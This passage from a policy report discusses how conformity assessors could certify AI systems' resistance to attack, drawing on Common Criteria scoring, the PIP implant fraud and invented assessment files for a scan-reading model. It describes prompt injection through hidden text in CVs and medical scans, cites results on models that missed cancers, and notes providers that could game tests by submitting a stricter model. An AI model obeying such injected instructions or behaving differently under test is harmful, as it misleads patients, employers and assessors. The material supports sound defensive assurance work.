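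Europe addressed injection attacks with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. According to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), it was approved in October 2024 "for provisional application", with an initial validity of three years. That was seven years after the standard on presentation attacks. According to SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish catalogue entry for the current edition, a laboratory tests how well a system detects injected data and whether it still accepts legitimate users, but doesn't test masks or photos, which ISO/IEC 30107 covers. The specification also excludes injected fakes that the system rejects because of poor picture quality. This is sensible if the purpose is to keep clumsy attacks from improving the score. A test of the CV tool would benefit from a similar rule, under which a manipulated CV that the software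 cannot open would not count as a failed attack.

ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* also proposes a worldwide standard, on the grounds that a uniform evaluation method would make evidence more reliable and help research teams in different countries cooperate. Until such a standard exists, a customer outside Europe may receive an injection test report based on a method the laboratory designed itself.

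### The best-developed test covers mostly systems outside the high-risk list

The bank's app is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. Annex III, point 1, lists remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Recital 17 explains that one-to-one verification is likely to affect fundamental rights less than searching for a face among many. The exclusion covers unlocking a phone, opening a bank account and entering an office, which are the uses for which laboratories and industry bodies developed their levels.

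Someone trying to defeat a remote identification system, which is high-risk, usually wants to avoid being recognised, whereas a thief using a bank's app wants to be recognised as somebody else. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines error rates for people who hide their identity, but the commercial test levels concentrate on impostors. A provider may sell the same face-matching engine for both purposes and put a mask test from the bank's project into the file for the police system. The notified body would need to notice that the test measured resistance to impersonation, not evasion.

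The distress-scoring software is further from ISO/IEC 30107, which concerns systems that recognise individuals, because it does not identify callers. No laboratory level exists for a background sound that raises a distress score. The method would still transfer fairly easily. Testers would group the manipulated recordings by how they made them, report the result for the worst group, state the time and equipment allowed, and measure how many honest callers the defence misplaces in the queue.

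### How Common Criteria rates an attacker

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international framework for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards, passport chips and firewalls. The manufacturer writes a security target, which states what the product protects, which threats it must withstand and the assumed operating conditions. An accredited laboratory examines the design, searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

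The evaluator carries out attacks as part of the procedure. Even at the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses and runs penetration tests. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, by contrast, a notified body has to run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests.

For each attack that works, or might work with more effort, the evaluator adds up points for five factors: the time needed, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the product, their opportunity to access it, and their equipment. A higher total means a more demanding attack. On the scale in the accompanying evaluation manual, ISO/IEC 18045, an attack that takes a day or less scores 0 for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. For expertise, a layman scores 0 and an expert 6. The table applies the general version of the scale to two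 attacks on AI systems. The scores are illustrative, since no evaluator has rated these products.

| Factor | Applicant hides a sentence in a CV | Hospital insider alters a scan so that the software misses a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
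| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 0 | 15 |

An attacker with "basic" potential can carry out an attack with fewer than 10 points, so a product vulnerable to one fails even the lowest level. Attacks with 10 to 13 points require "enhanced-basic" potential, those with 14 to 19 "moderate", and those with 20 to 24 "high". The easiest successful attack determines the product's rating. If the altered scan is the easiest attack on the tumour software, the software counts as resistant to enhanced-basic attackers and would fail an evaluation at the moderate level. The CV tool would get no rating.

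The certificate gives the result of the vulnerability analysis as a code from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Levels 1 and 2 indicate resistance to attackers with basic attack potential, level 3 enhanced-basic, level 4 moderate and level 5 high. A buyer of a chip certified at AVA_VAN.5 knows that the evaluators found no practical attack rated below 25 points on a public scale. The employer with the CV tool has only the provider's declaration of conformity, which gives no comparable information.

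The European Union has turned this practice into its first cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, which has applied since February 2025. EUCC's "substantial" assurance level corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and its "high" level to AVA_VAN.3 and above. Manufacturers can't certify themselves. A certificate lasts for at most five years, during which its holder must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse their impact and report to the certification body. This is stricter than the AI Act, which lets the provider of the CV tool judge alone whether a newly published attack matters.

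### What these certificates turned out to be worth

Evaluations for high-level security certificates have missed serious flaws. In 2017, researchers led by Masaryk University in Brno showed that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys, which let an attacker work out the secret key from the public one. Certified chips contained the library, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards. In 2024, the French security company NinjaLab described another flaw in Infineon's code, which had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. To exploit it, an attacker needed physical access to the chip, expert knowledge and laboratory equipment.

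Both discoveries took cryptography specialists a long time, and most criminals could not carry out the second attack. The certificates were wrong about particular attacks, but the certified products were still much harder to attack than language models are. A Common Criteria evaluator who got results like those of the AI agents in the Google DeepMind experiments would stop the evaluation.

The manufacturer's control over the security target is an older weakness. The manufacturer chooses what the evaluator examines and what to assume about the product's surroundings, so a product can hold a genuine certificate for functions that the buyer does not use. The maker of the tumour software, for example, might assume that only authorised staff can change image files. The attack by the insider in the table would then count as a broken assumption rather than a flaw in the product, and the evaluation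 would not cover it.

### What would carry over to AI models

The description of the attacker carries over best to AI systems. The five factors cover most of a threat model, and they give a provider and an assessor a common scale to use when they disagree about it. The opportunity factor can include the number of attempts an attacker gets, which prEN 18282 might leave out. A certificate for the CV tool could state that the tool resists applicants who have a week, public tools and no access to the scores.

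The points are less stable for AI than for chips. The evaluator adds 6 points when an attack needs an expert, because experts are scarce. If an AI agent can do the expert's part of the scan attack, a layman can carry it out and the total falls from 15 to 9, below the threshold for any rating, even though the software has not changed. Common Criteria already handles a similar problem, since evaluators take a working attack tool into account once someone publishes it. But AI agents improve with every model release and can be used against many products at once, so a rating might need to be repeated every few months instead of every five years.

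Chip evaluators also work from a slowly growing catalogue of attack methods that laboratories, manufacturers and certification bodies maintain together. It gives a new evaluator a reasonable idea of where to look. No equivalent list emerged from the experiments on language-model defences.

A successful attack is also harder to define for a system that ranks applicants than for a chip. An attacker either extracts the chip's key or fails to, whereas a hidden sentence in a CV may raise the applicant by one place in half the runs. Before an evaluator could assign any points, the security target would have to specify how much the ranking must change, how often and for which pools of applicants. A manufacturer could write such a target under Common Criteria, but the framework contains no guidance on choosing the numbers.

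### Pilot schemes for certifying AI

Several European testing bodies and regulators started to assess AI before the AI Act existed. Their schemes treat attackers very differently.

In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. Its section on security and robustness requires the provider to assess threats such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data, test its models against them, take countermeasures and deal with the remaining risk. An auditor, usually from an accounting firm, then examines whether the provider did so and writes a report for the provider's customers. Of the schemes discussed here, AIC4 comes closest to requiring attack tests, but the provider runs them and the catalogue sets no maximum success rate for the attacks.

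France's national testing laboratory, LNE, began certifying AI processes in the same year. Its auditors look at how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI. A certificate shows that the company has procedures for testing, including for robustness, and covers everything the company builds under them. It does not show how any particular product reacts to an attack. LNE also tests AI products as a separate service.

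TÜV AUSTRIA developed an audit catalogue with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The catalogue first covered low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. In its central test, the provider precisely defines where the system will operate, the assessor draws a random sample of cases from that domain, and the system must reach a minimum performance on the sample. This is a strong test for accidental failures, and stronger than an audit of procedures, but it doesn't measure resistance to attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random.

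The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning in aviation since 2021, first for systems that assist a human and later for those that work in a team with one. It also worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on how to assure a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Most of that work concerned whether performance on test data carries over to flight. The guidance treats attacks as information-security risks that the applicant must identify and reduce, as aviation does with hacking generally. The emphasis on performance is understandable, because an aircraft's camera is harder for a stranger to reach than a recruiter's inbox.

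There seems to be no public record for any of the four schemes of how many applicants failed, what attack success rates the testers measured or whether someone later broke a certified system. Without this information, nobody outside the schemes can check whether a certificate predicts how well a system resists attack. Smart-card certification is easier to judge because outsiders buy the chips, attack them and publish what they find. Outsiders can seldom do the same with an AI system that a company has certified for internal use.

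### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The PIP case is the most detailed public record of a notified body failing to detect that a product differed from its file. Although the case involved neither AI nor hackers, the manufacturer behaved much like an adaptive attacker.

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. Breast implants moved to the highest risk class for medical devices in 2003, so PIP also needed approval of their design. It submitted the design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued the certificate on 15 March, 19 days later. These dates come from the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. In March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency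 found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the file. The criminal investigation dated the fraud to October 2002. The government advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Before these visits, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid all traces of the unapproved one, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The auditors therefore saw only conforming production. An AI provider could do something similar with less effort by sending the assessor a model with stricter filters than the one it sells. A notified body that tests its own copy of the system would need to verify that customers receive the same version.

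The evidence of the fraud was in PIP's own books. The company deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from its database, but did not falsify the figures for the approved gel. Purchases of approved gel collapsed from 2002, and there were none in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department during their visits between November 2004 and February 2009. According to the French courts, an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, and so would asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

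TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was far more complicated than this. PIP bought many materials and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to isolate the orders for one gel, work out how much each implant needed and allow for old stock. The company also pointed out that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants ruptured between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. In its public response, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it describes itself as a victim of a sophisticated fraud, which the criminal courts confirmed, and maintains that its task was to verify procedures, not to test finished products.

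The rupture figures show that relying on monitoring data is risky, because a product that had departed from its certified design for years looked normal in the incident statistics.

### Schmitt and when an assessor must look harder

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much the law on medical devices required of a notified body. The EU court answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

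The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect the manufacturer's business records. Under the directive, the body "may" do these things. But if there is evidence that a device might not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can remain in force. The court reasoned that the duty to suspend or withdraw certificates would otherwise be a "dead letter", since a body could ignore every sign that a device did not comply.

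The court found that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but that this alone did not give patients a right to damages under EU law, even though the directive required the bodies to carry liability insurance. National law decides whether a careless body has to pay compensation, as long as it treats such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make them practically impossible.

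The ruling concerned a directive that has since been replaced, but its reasoning fits the AI Act well. Annex VII lets a notified body take steps such as running additional tests during an audit, and Article 44 requires it to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements. If a court read these provisions in the same way, the notified body for the distress-scoring software would not have to attack it at every audit, but would have to act if a researcher published a sound that moved callers up the queue. It might also have to act on contradictions in the file, such as a report of two weeks' expert testing alongside logs that show forty attempts. No court has ruled on this under the AI Act.

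The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to audit each manufacturer without notice at least once every five years, including the maker of the tumour software. Annex VII of the AI Act does not mention unannounced visits. For software, an unannounced purchase would be more useful than a visit, because the assessor could open an account as an ordinary customer and run the attack tests on whatever version it received.

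### What the courts decided afterwards

In February 2020, Germany's Bundesgerichtshof decided that patients cannot rely on the contract between TÜV Rheinland and PIP, because PIP entered into it to gain market access, not to protect patients. But the court accepted that a notified body can owe patients damages in tort, because the rules on conformity assessment exist to protect them. A health insurer had sued to recover about €50,000 for operations on 26 women, and the court sent the case back to a court in Nuremberg to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties.

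French courts went further, and since a 2018 ruling by the Cour de cassation, evidence of a defect has obliged a notified body to examine the devices or the purchase records, or to visit without warning. The law firm Jones Day warned in *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) that stricter duties would put more strain on a system already short of notified bodies. In May 2021, a Paris appeal court ruled in favour of women in a case brought by 2,700 of them, as Cyprus Mail's *French court victims of PIP breast implant scandal should be compensated* (2021) reported. In February 2023, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

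The Cour de cassation confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, caution and vigilance. It overturned part of the judgment because the lower court had held the company responsible for implants made from April 2001, before the fraud began and before the November 2004 audit that should have uncovered it. It sent the remaining questions to an appeal court in Lyon. Liability thus depends on when the assessor could have found the evidence. For an AI system, the corresponding date might be the day an attack became public.

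Two more Cour de cassation rulings in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections or not inspecting in response to warning signs (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). In January 2026, the commercial court in Toulon set final damages of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, most of them British, the news agency EFE reported. Earlier payments had been advances. The victims' lawyer expects more such judgments over the next two years.

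### Whether paid assessors are lenient

A provider usually chooses and pays its notified body and can take the next contract elsewhere, so an assessor with a reputation for rejecting files may lose business. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) use "audit washing" for contractors catering to their clients' interests and "audit capture" for a company using its market power against an auditor. They reserve the term third-party audit for work by people with no contract with the developer, such as researchers, journalists and regulators. A notified body under contract would not meet that definition, although they also count external certification as a form of independent audit. They recommend giving outside researchers access to data and models, which the AI Act does not do.

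The PIP litigation contains some direct evidence of leniency. *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second Cour de cassation judgment from May 2023, concerns auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company who found large and recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling. They played these down in their reports and recommended keeping the certificate, while their relationship with PIP grew closer. The auditors had seen the problems themselves, so they were not simply deceived. This is a single case, known because it went badly, and it cannot show how often assessors behave like this.

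Better evidence on frequency comes from outside product certification. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their emissions.

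The Digital Omnibus moves slightly in this direction in cases where the Commission, not the provider, will choose the notified body. Repeated measurements would be harder to copy in adversarial testing. A second team measuring the same chimney can expect the same result, but a second team's failure to break the distress score does not prove that the first team was honest. Only a successful attack would be informative, and it would still be unclear whether the first team should have found it.

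Accreditation is the usual answer to the charge that assessors are too lenient. Jacobs and colleagues explain that each member state has a single accreditation body, which acts as a non-profit public authority and monitors the private assessors. An assessor that does poor work risks losing its accreditation and therefore all its customers, and that risk should outweigh the income from any one customer. This works if the accreditation body can recognise a poor assessment. But it mostly examines procedures and competence and observes some audits, and TÜV Rheinland could have shown it records of regular visits, reports and renewals for PIP throughout the fraud. With attack tests, the accreditation body would have to judge whether two weeks of failed attacks were due to a strong product or weak testers.

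Liability gives the assessor a more direct reason for care, since compensating 371 women at up to €47,000 each is expensive and thousands of other claims remain. But the Toulon judgment came almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered, and the auditors who signed the reports could hardly have foreseen it. The women could also prove which product they had received and that it was defective. A rejected applicant would have to show that a rival's CV contained hidden text, that the text changed the ranking and that a careful assessor would have noticed. The CV tool has no outside assessor to sue, so such a claim is hypothetical.

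Liability also depends on what the assessor was required to do. The French courts could point out that PIP had made implants without buying the gel they were supposed to contain. If the final version of prEN 18282 lets the provider choose its own limit for successful attacks, a notified body that accepts a generous limit will have followed the rules, and a victim will find it hard to argue that the body was careless.

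## What a robustness file should contain

Customers and courts can hold an assessor only to what a certificate claims. A certificate could make no claim about adversarial input, claim that the provider followed a sound process, or claim that the system withstood a specified attacker with a specified budget on a specified date. The last is the most useful, as long as the file also shows what happens when an attack succeeds.

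### Three claims a certificate could make

The CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282 comes closest to the view that a certificate should cover the process, since it offers no guarantee against attacks. This view has practical advantages because two assessors can check the same steps and agree, and good procedures keep working after the assessor has left.

A sound process does not by itself make a system hard to attack. Even if the committee's process includes attack tests, they help little when the provider also sets the pass mark. A hospital that reads "certified" will assume that somebody checked the system itself.

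*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim about a specific attacker who tries to use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. This attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The claim covers only about the next month, and the developer has to keep testing to renew it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

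A budget in a test may not correspond to a budget in real life. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers can measure how hard it is to get past a defence, but that relating this to the overall risk needs more research. It proposes giving testers extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. Clymer and colleagues also require testers who are more competent on average than the attackers they represent. Neither measure helps against a method that nobody has invented yet. Dating the claim reduces this problem, because "withstood this attacker in May" remains true after a new attack appears in June, while "resists adversarial input" does not.

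Several findings could support leaving adversarial input out of certificates altogether, though no prominent author seems to argue for this. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) call prompt injection "likely to be a fundamental problem" of language models, because the model is following the instructions it receives. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every system it tested remained open to some form of bypass, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Someone could conclude that any statement about attacks in a certificate will mislead its reader.

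Leaving resilience to attack out of the assessment would mislead the reader more than reporting weak evidence. The law requires resilience, so a declaration of conformity implies it even if the assessment contains no evidence for it. If the evidence is too weak and a successful attack could do irreversible harm, the assessor should refuse the certificate. Clusmann and colleagues want developers to harden such systems against attack, ideally before approval as medical devices.

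### Assurance cases

An assurance case is one way to organise the evidence for a claim about a stated attacker. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use with respect to a property such as safety, security or reliability. When the property is safety, it is called a safety case. Industry standards such as ISO 26262, which covers electronics in cars, promote the method.

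Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that links the main claim to smaller claims and to the evidence for each. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes such an argument for SMIRK, an automotive system. The argument relies partly on a monitor that checks, while the system is running, for input unlike the training data. Such a monitor is better suited to accidents than to attacks, since an attacker can try to build input that looks ordinary.

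Clymer and colleagues worked out a complete safety case for a hypothetical developer. Specialists first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records each tester's number of successes against the hours spent. The developer uses these records and expert estimates of how long real attackers would persist to calculate how much risk the assistant adds. After release, testers keep searching for weaknesses, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a threshold.

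An assessor could use the curves directly, and unlike a single success rate, they show how an attacker's success grows with effort. The estimate of how long real attackers would persist is harder to apply to scans, since nobody has good data on people who tamper with them.

The case also states assumptions that a test report usually leaves out, such as that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product and that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Each assumption needs its own evidence, so an assessor can check them one at a time. However, like the chain of steps in prEN 18282, the case omits any attack the provider didn't think of.

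The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, divides similar work into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and against whom, lists the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and writes a justification based on all of this. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or review it.

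These principles, like the safety case, are about users who misuse a powerful model, but with high-risk systems the user is often the victim. A developer can close the account of someone who keeps asking for dangerous instructions, but the maker of the scan software has no account to close when an outside clinic sends a manipulated image. The provider therefore has fewer safeguards and depends more on limiting harm.

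### What the assessor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and the ability to retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

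Some researchers argue that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. White-box access allows stronger attacks, including attacks on the model's internal representation of an input. With access to separate components, an assessor can tell whether a good result comes from the model or from a filter in front of it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it carries less risk than deeper access, works with any type of model, and shows how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when deeper access is needed. For the scan software, that depends on the attack. Against altered pixels, testers without the model's gradient may badly underestimate what an attacker could do. Against hidden text, Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box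 methods are competitive, and the search that broke the agent defences described earlier used the system's responses, not the model's parameters. Annex VII allows access to the model only as a last resort. This restriction matters less for text attacks, as long as the assessor can switch off the filters and see the provider's own failed tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the whole company. The top two are not yet feasible, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software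 recognised emissions tests. From a similar label on an attack test, a hospital could learn whether the assessor had seen the model or only the provider's summary.

The levels were written for developers of the most capable models, and Brundage heads an institute that promotes such audits. Two of the proposals would still suit notified bodies well: auditors should choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and review the system again after major changes.

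### Two files for one kind of product

This example is invented, as are all the figures in the two files. Suppose the maker of the scan software adds a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The new version reads a chest scan and the referral letter, marks suspected tumours and drafts a report for the radiologist. It is a medical device that a notified body must assess.

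The threat is plausible. Clusmann and colleagues took images from 18 patients with clearly visible, confirmed cancers and added text instructing the model to report that the organ was healthy. Some of the text was so faint or small that a person would probably overlook it. An attacker needs access to the images but not to the model, and the images often come from outside practices on a disc or through a server. The table shows how often four models missed the cancer.

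| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an inserted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These were general-purpose models from 2024, and they missed many cancers even without an attack, so the rates do not transfer to a current medical product. The failure of simple defences is more informative. The team tried instructing the models to behave ethically, adding a second model as a supervisor, and doing both. None of these defences worked for three of the models, but the ethical instruction reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

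Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 surgical video clips. A false status message shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, from 80% to 50%. Attacks also caused false alarms. Qwen 2.5-VL correctly recognised clips with no bleeding 70% of the time without an attack and 3% of the time with one. The team acknowledges there is little evidence on how common such attacks are in practice.

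Now suppose the notified body receives two files from competing makers of such a product.

**File A** reports a test with 2,000 scans containing hidden instructions from published collections. The instructions changed the drafted report for 4 scans (0.2%). The file gives the model version and the date.

**File B** reports a test by three outside specialists, who each worked for 15 days after the provider had finished its defences. They knew how the product worked but did not have the model's parameters. They could make up to 200 attempts on each of 60 scans with a known tumour, and they made the draft omit the tumour in 21 cases (35%). The product also has a separate image detector that reads no text, and the language model cannot remove the detector's marks. In 2 of the 21 cases, the detector also missed the tumour, so neither the detector nor the draft alerted the radiologist to it. The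 provider will repeat the test whenever it replaces the language model or someone publishes a relevant attack, and at least every six months.

For File A, the assessor needs to find out what the 0.2% means:

- Did the provider train its defence on the same collections?
- Did the test include the software that imports scans and letters, or only the model?
- What was the success rate with the defences switched off?
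- Does a "changed" report mean that the tumour disappeared, and did anyone look for invented tumours?
- What does the radiologist see when an attack works?

Good answers would make the file more credible, but the file would still not show how the product handles an attacker who adapts. The assessor can require a test of this under point 4.4 of Annex VII. The 2,000 scans remain useful for checking later updates.

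For File B, the assessor should ask whether the testers could break a deliberately weakened version of the product. If they could not, their failure on the other 39 scans is little evidence that the product is robust. The assessor should also ask how many attempts each of the 21 successes took. If successes were still arriving steadily near the 200th attempt, an attacker who made more attempts would have succeeded on more scans.

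The image detector deserves the most attention because the whole argument depends on it. The testers inserted text, which the detector ignores. But someone who can insert text into a scan can probably alter its pixels too, and might suppress both the mark and the mention. Unless the testers tried this, the assessor cannot treat the detector as an independent safeguard.

The provider may also argue that a radiologist looks at every scan. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that human oversight of the video display is not a sufficient safeguard, because hidden text can look like a normal part of the interface. Their objection is weaker here because a radiologist looks for the tumour, not the text. But a busy radiologist may look less carefully at a scan when the draft describes it as normal. The provider could measure this by giving radiologists some scans with false drafts.

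File B gives more assurance, even though its headline result is much worse. It records who attacked, how hard they tried and what harm the patient would have suffered. With only 60 scans, the true rate at which both safeguards fail could be as high as about 10%, and the provider must justify that risk. The assessor could still reject the product, for example if altered pixels defeat the detector. File A's product might be safer, but the file doesn't show this. If assessors compared only the 0.2% and 35% results, they would favour the provider that tested less thoroughly, and other providers would soon do the same.

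File B also supports a statement that a hospital can use. In tests that ended in May 2028, three specialists who did not have the model's parameters and were allowed 200 attempts per scan hid the tumour from both the draft and the detector in 2 of 60 scans. The medical-device certificate contains no separate finding on Article 15, so the provider would have to put this result in the instructions for use, which clause 12.7 of prEN 18282 covers.

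### The list of evidence

The questions about the two files lead to the following list.

| Item in the file | Weakness it guards against |
|---|---|
| Threat model, including the number of attempts and the attackers left out | A result that applies only to careless attackers |
| Description of the whole product, from data import to display | Tests that cover only the model |
| Definition of a successful attack, fixed before testing and covering false alarms | A definition chosen to make the result look better |
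| Fixed suite, run with and without the defences | Crediting a defence for the strength of the underlying model, and missing a decline after an update |
| Adaptive test of the finished version, with the testers' experience, tools and hours | Defences that stop only known attacks |
| Successes by number of attempts, for each type of attack | An average that hides a persistent attacker or one weak spot |
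| Test of a deliberately weakened version by the same testers | Mistaking weak testers for a strong product |
| Limits on harm, with attacks aimed at those limits | Dependence on a model that will sometimes obey the attacker |
| Performance on ordinary cases with the defences on | A defence that rejects too many honest inputs |
| Record of what the testers and the assessor could access | A black-box result that readers take for a deeper one |
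| Conditions under which the result lapses, and a retest plan | An old result for a changed product or against new attacks |
| Argument linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions | A folder of reports from which nobody can draw a conclusion |

prEN 18282 has headings that could cover several of these items. Clause 11.2, "Life cycle triggers", presumably sets out when a provider must test again. If the final text requires a retest after a change of language model, it would settle part of the uncertainty about planned modifications. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a more ambitious approach in which monitoring data from the running system can trigger an update of the evidence and a new safety evaluation.

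### Cost and secrecy

None of these proposals includes a cost estimate for such a file. Brundage and colleagues write only that costs rise with the level of assurance and that automation may reduce some of them. File B would cost roughly €55,000, made up of €54,000 for 45 days of specialist work at an assumed €1,200 a day and about €1,200 for the 12,000 attempts at an assumed ten cents each. The six-monthly retests would cost extra. The test takes three weeks, not counting repairs or the notified body's own work.

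The maker of a cancer detector could probably afford this. A company of five people selling a CV tool might not, and the AI Act aims to reduce the burden on small providers. However, many items on the list, such as the threat model, the definition of success and the conditions for lapsing, take days, not weeks. Clymer and colleagues also describe versions of their method that need less effort. A model developer can test the model once for all its customers, though each customer still has to test its own import software. Limiting the harm may also be cheaper than more testing. If the CV tool shows recruiters all the text it extracted, including any that is invisible on the page, the provider depends less on the model ignoring hidden text.

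Those replies do not solve the problem of unequal effort. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit or hiring system assesses itself, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that high-risk uses such as loan decisions need an external assessment. A CV-tool provider that skips the expensive adaptive test therefore saves money, and probably nobody will notice. A standard could reduce this unfairness by requiring the cheap items from every provider and the adaptive test wherever a successful attack could cause serious harm.

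The other common objection is that a file full of successful attacks would help attackers if it leaked. The AI Security Institute's principles allow developers to withhold sensitive details from some of the parties involved and to publish a redacted justification. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, with a summary for everyone else. For access to the model, Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

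- Technical: the auditor runs tests through an interface that does not allow anyone to copy the parameters.
- Physical: the auditor works in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit the facilities they check.
- Legal: contracts and professional rules punish leaks, as in financial auditing.

They admit that the technical protection is unfinished, because some internal data could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. For most files, a simpler precaution would be enough. The provider could keep the working attacks on its own servers and let the assessor rerun them there, so the file contains only descriptions and results.

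Keeping the details confidential also means that nobody outside the notified body can notice if it asked for too little. Hartmann and colleagues point out that conformity assessments aim at compliance, while researchers and civil society audit systems to uncover harm. A published summary with the threat model, the number of attempts and the success rate would let outsiders compare products without learning how the attacks work.

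Providers may also fear that the file will be used against them in court. The maker in File B has documented 21 successful attacks, and a patient's lawyer could ask why it sold the product anyway. The maker in File A has almost nothing of this kind to disclose, which gives providers a reason not to test too thoroughly. An assessor can weaken that incentive by treating a file without any successful attacks as incomplete until the provider shows that capable people tried to attack the system.
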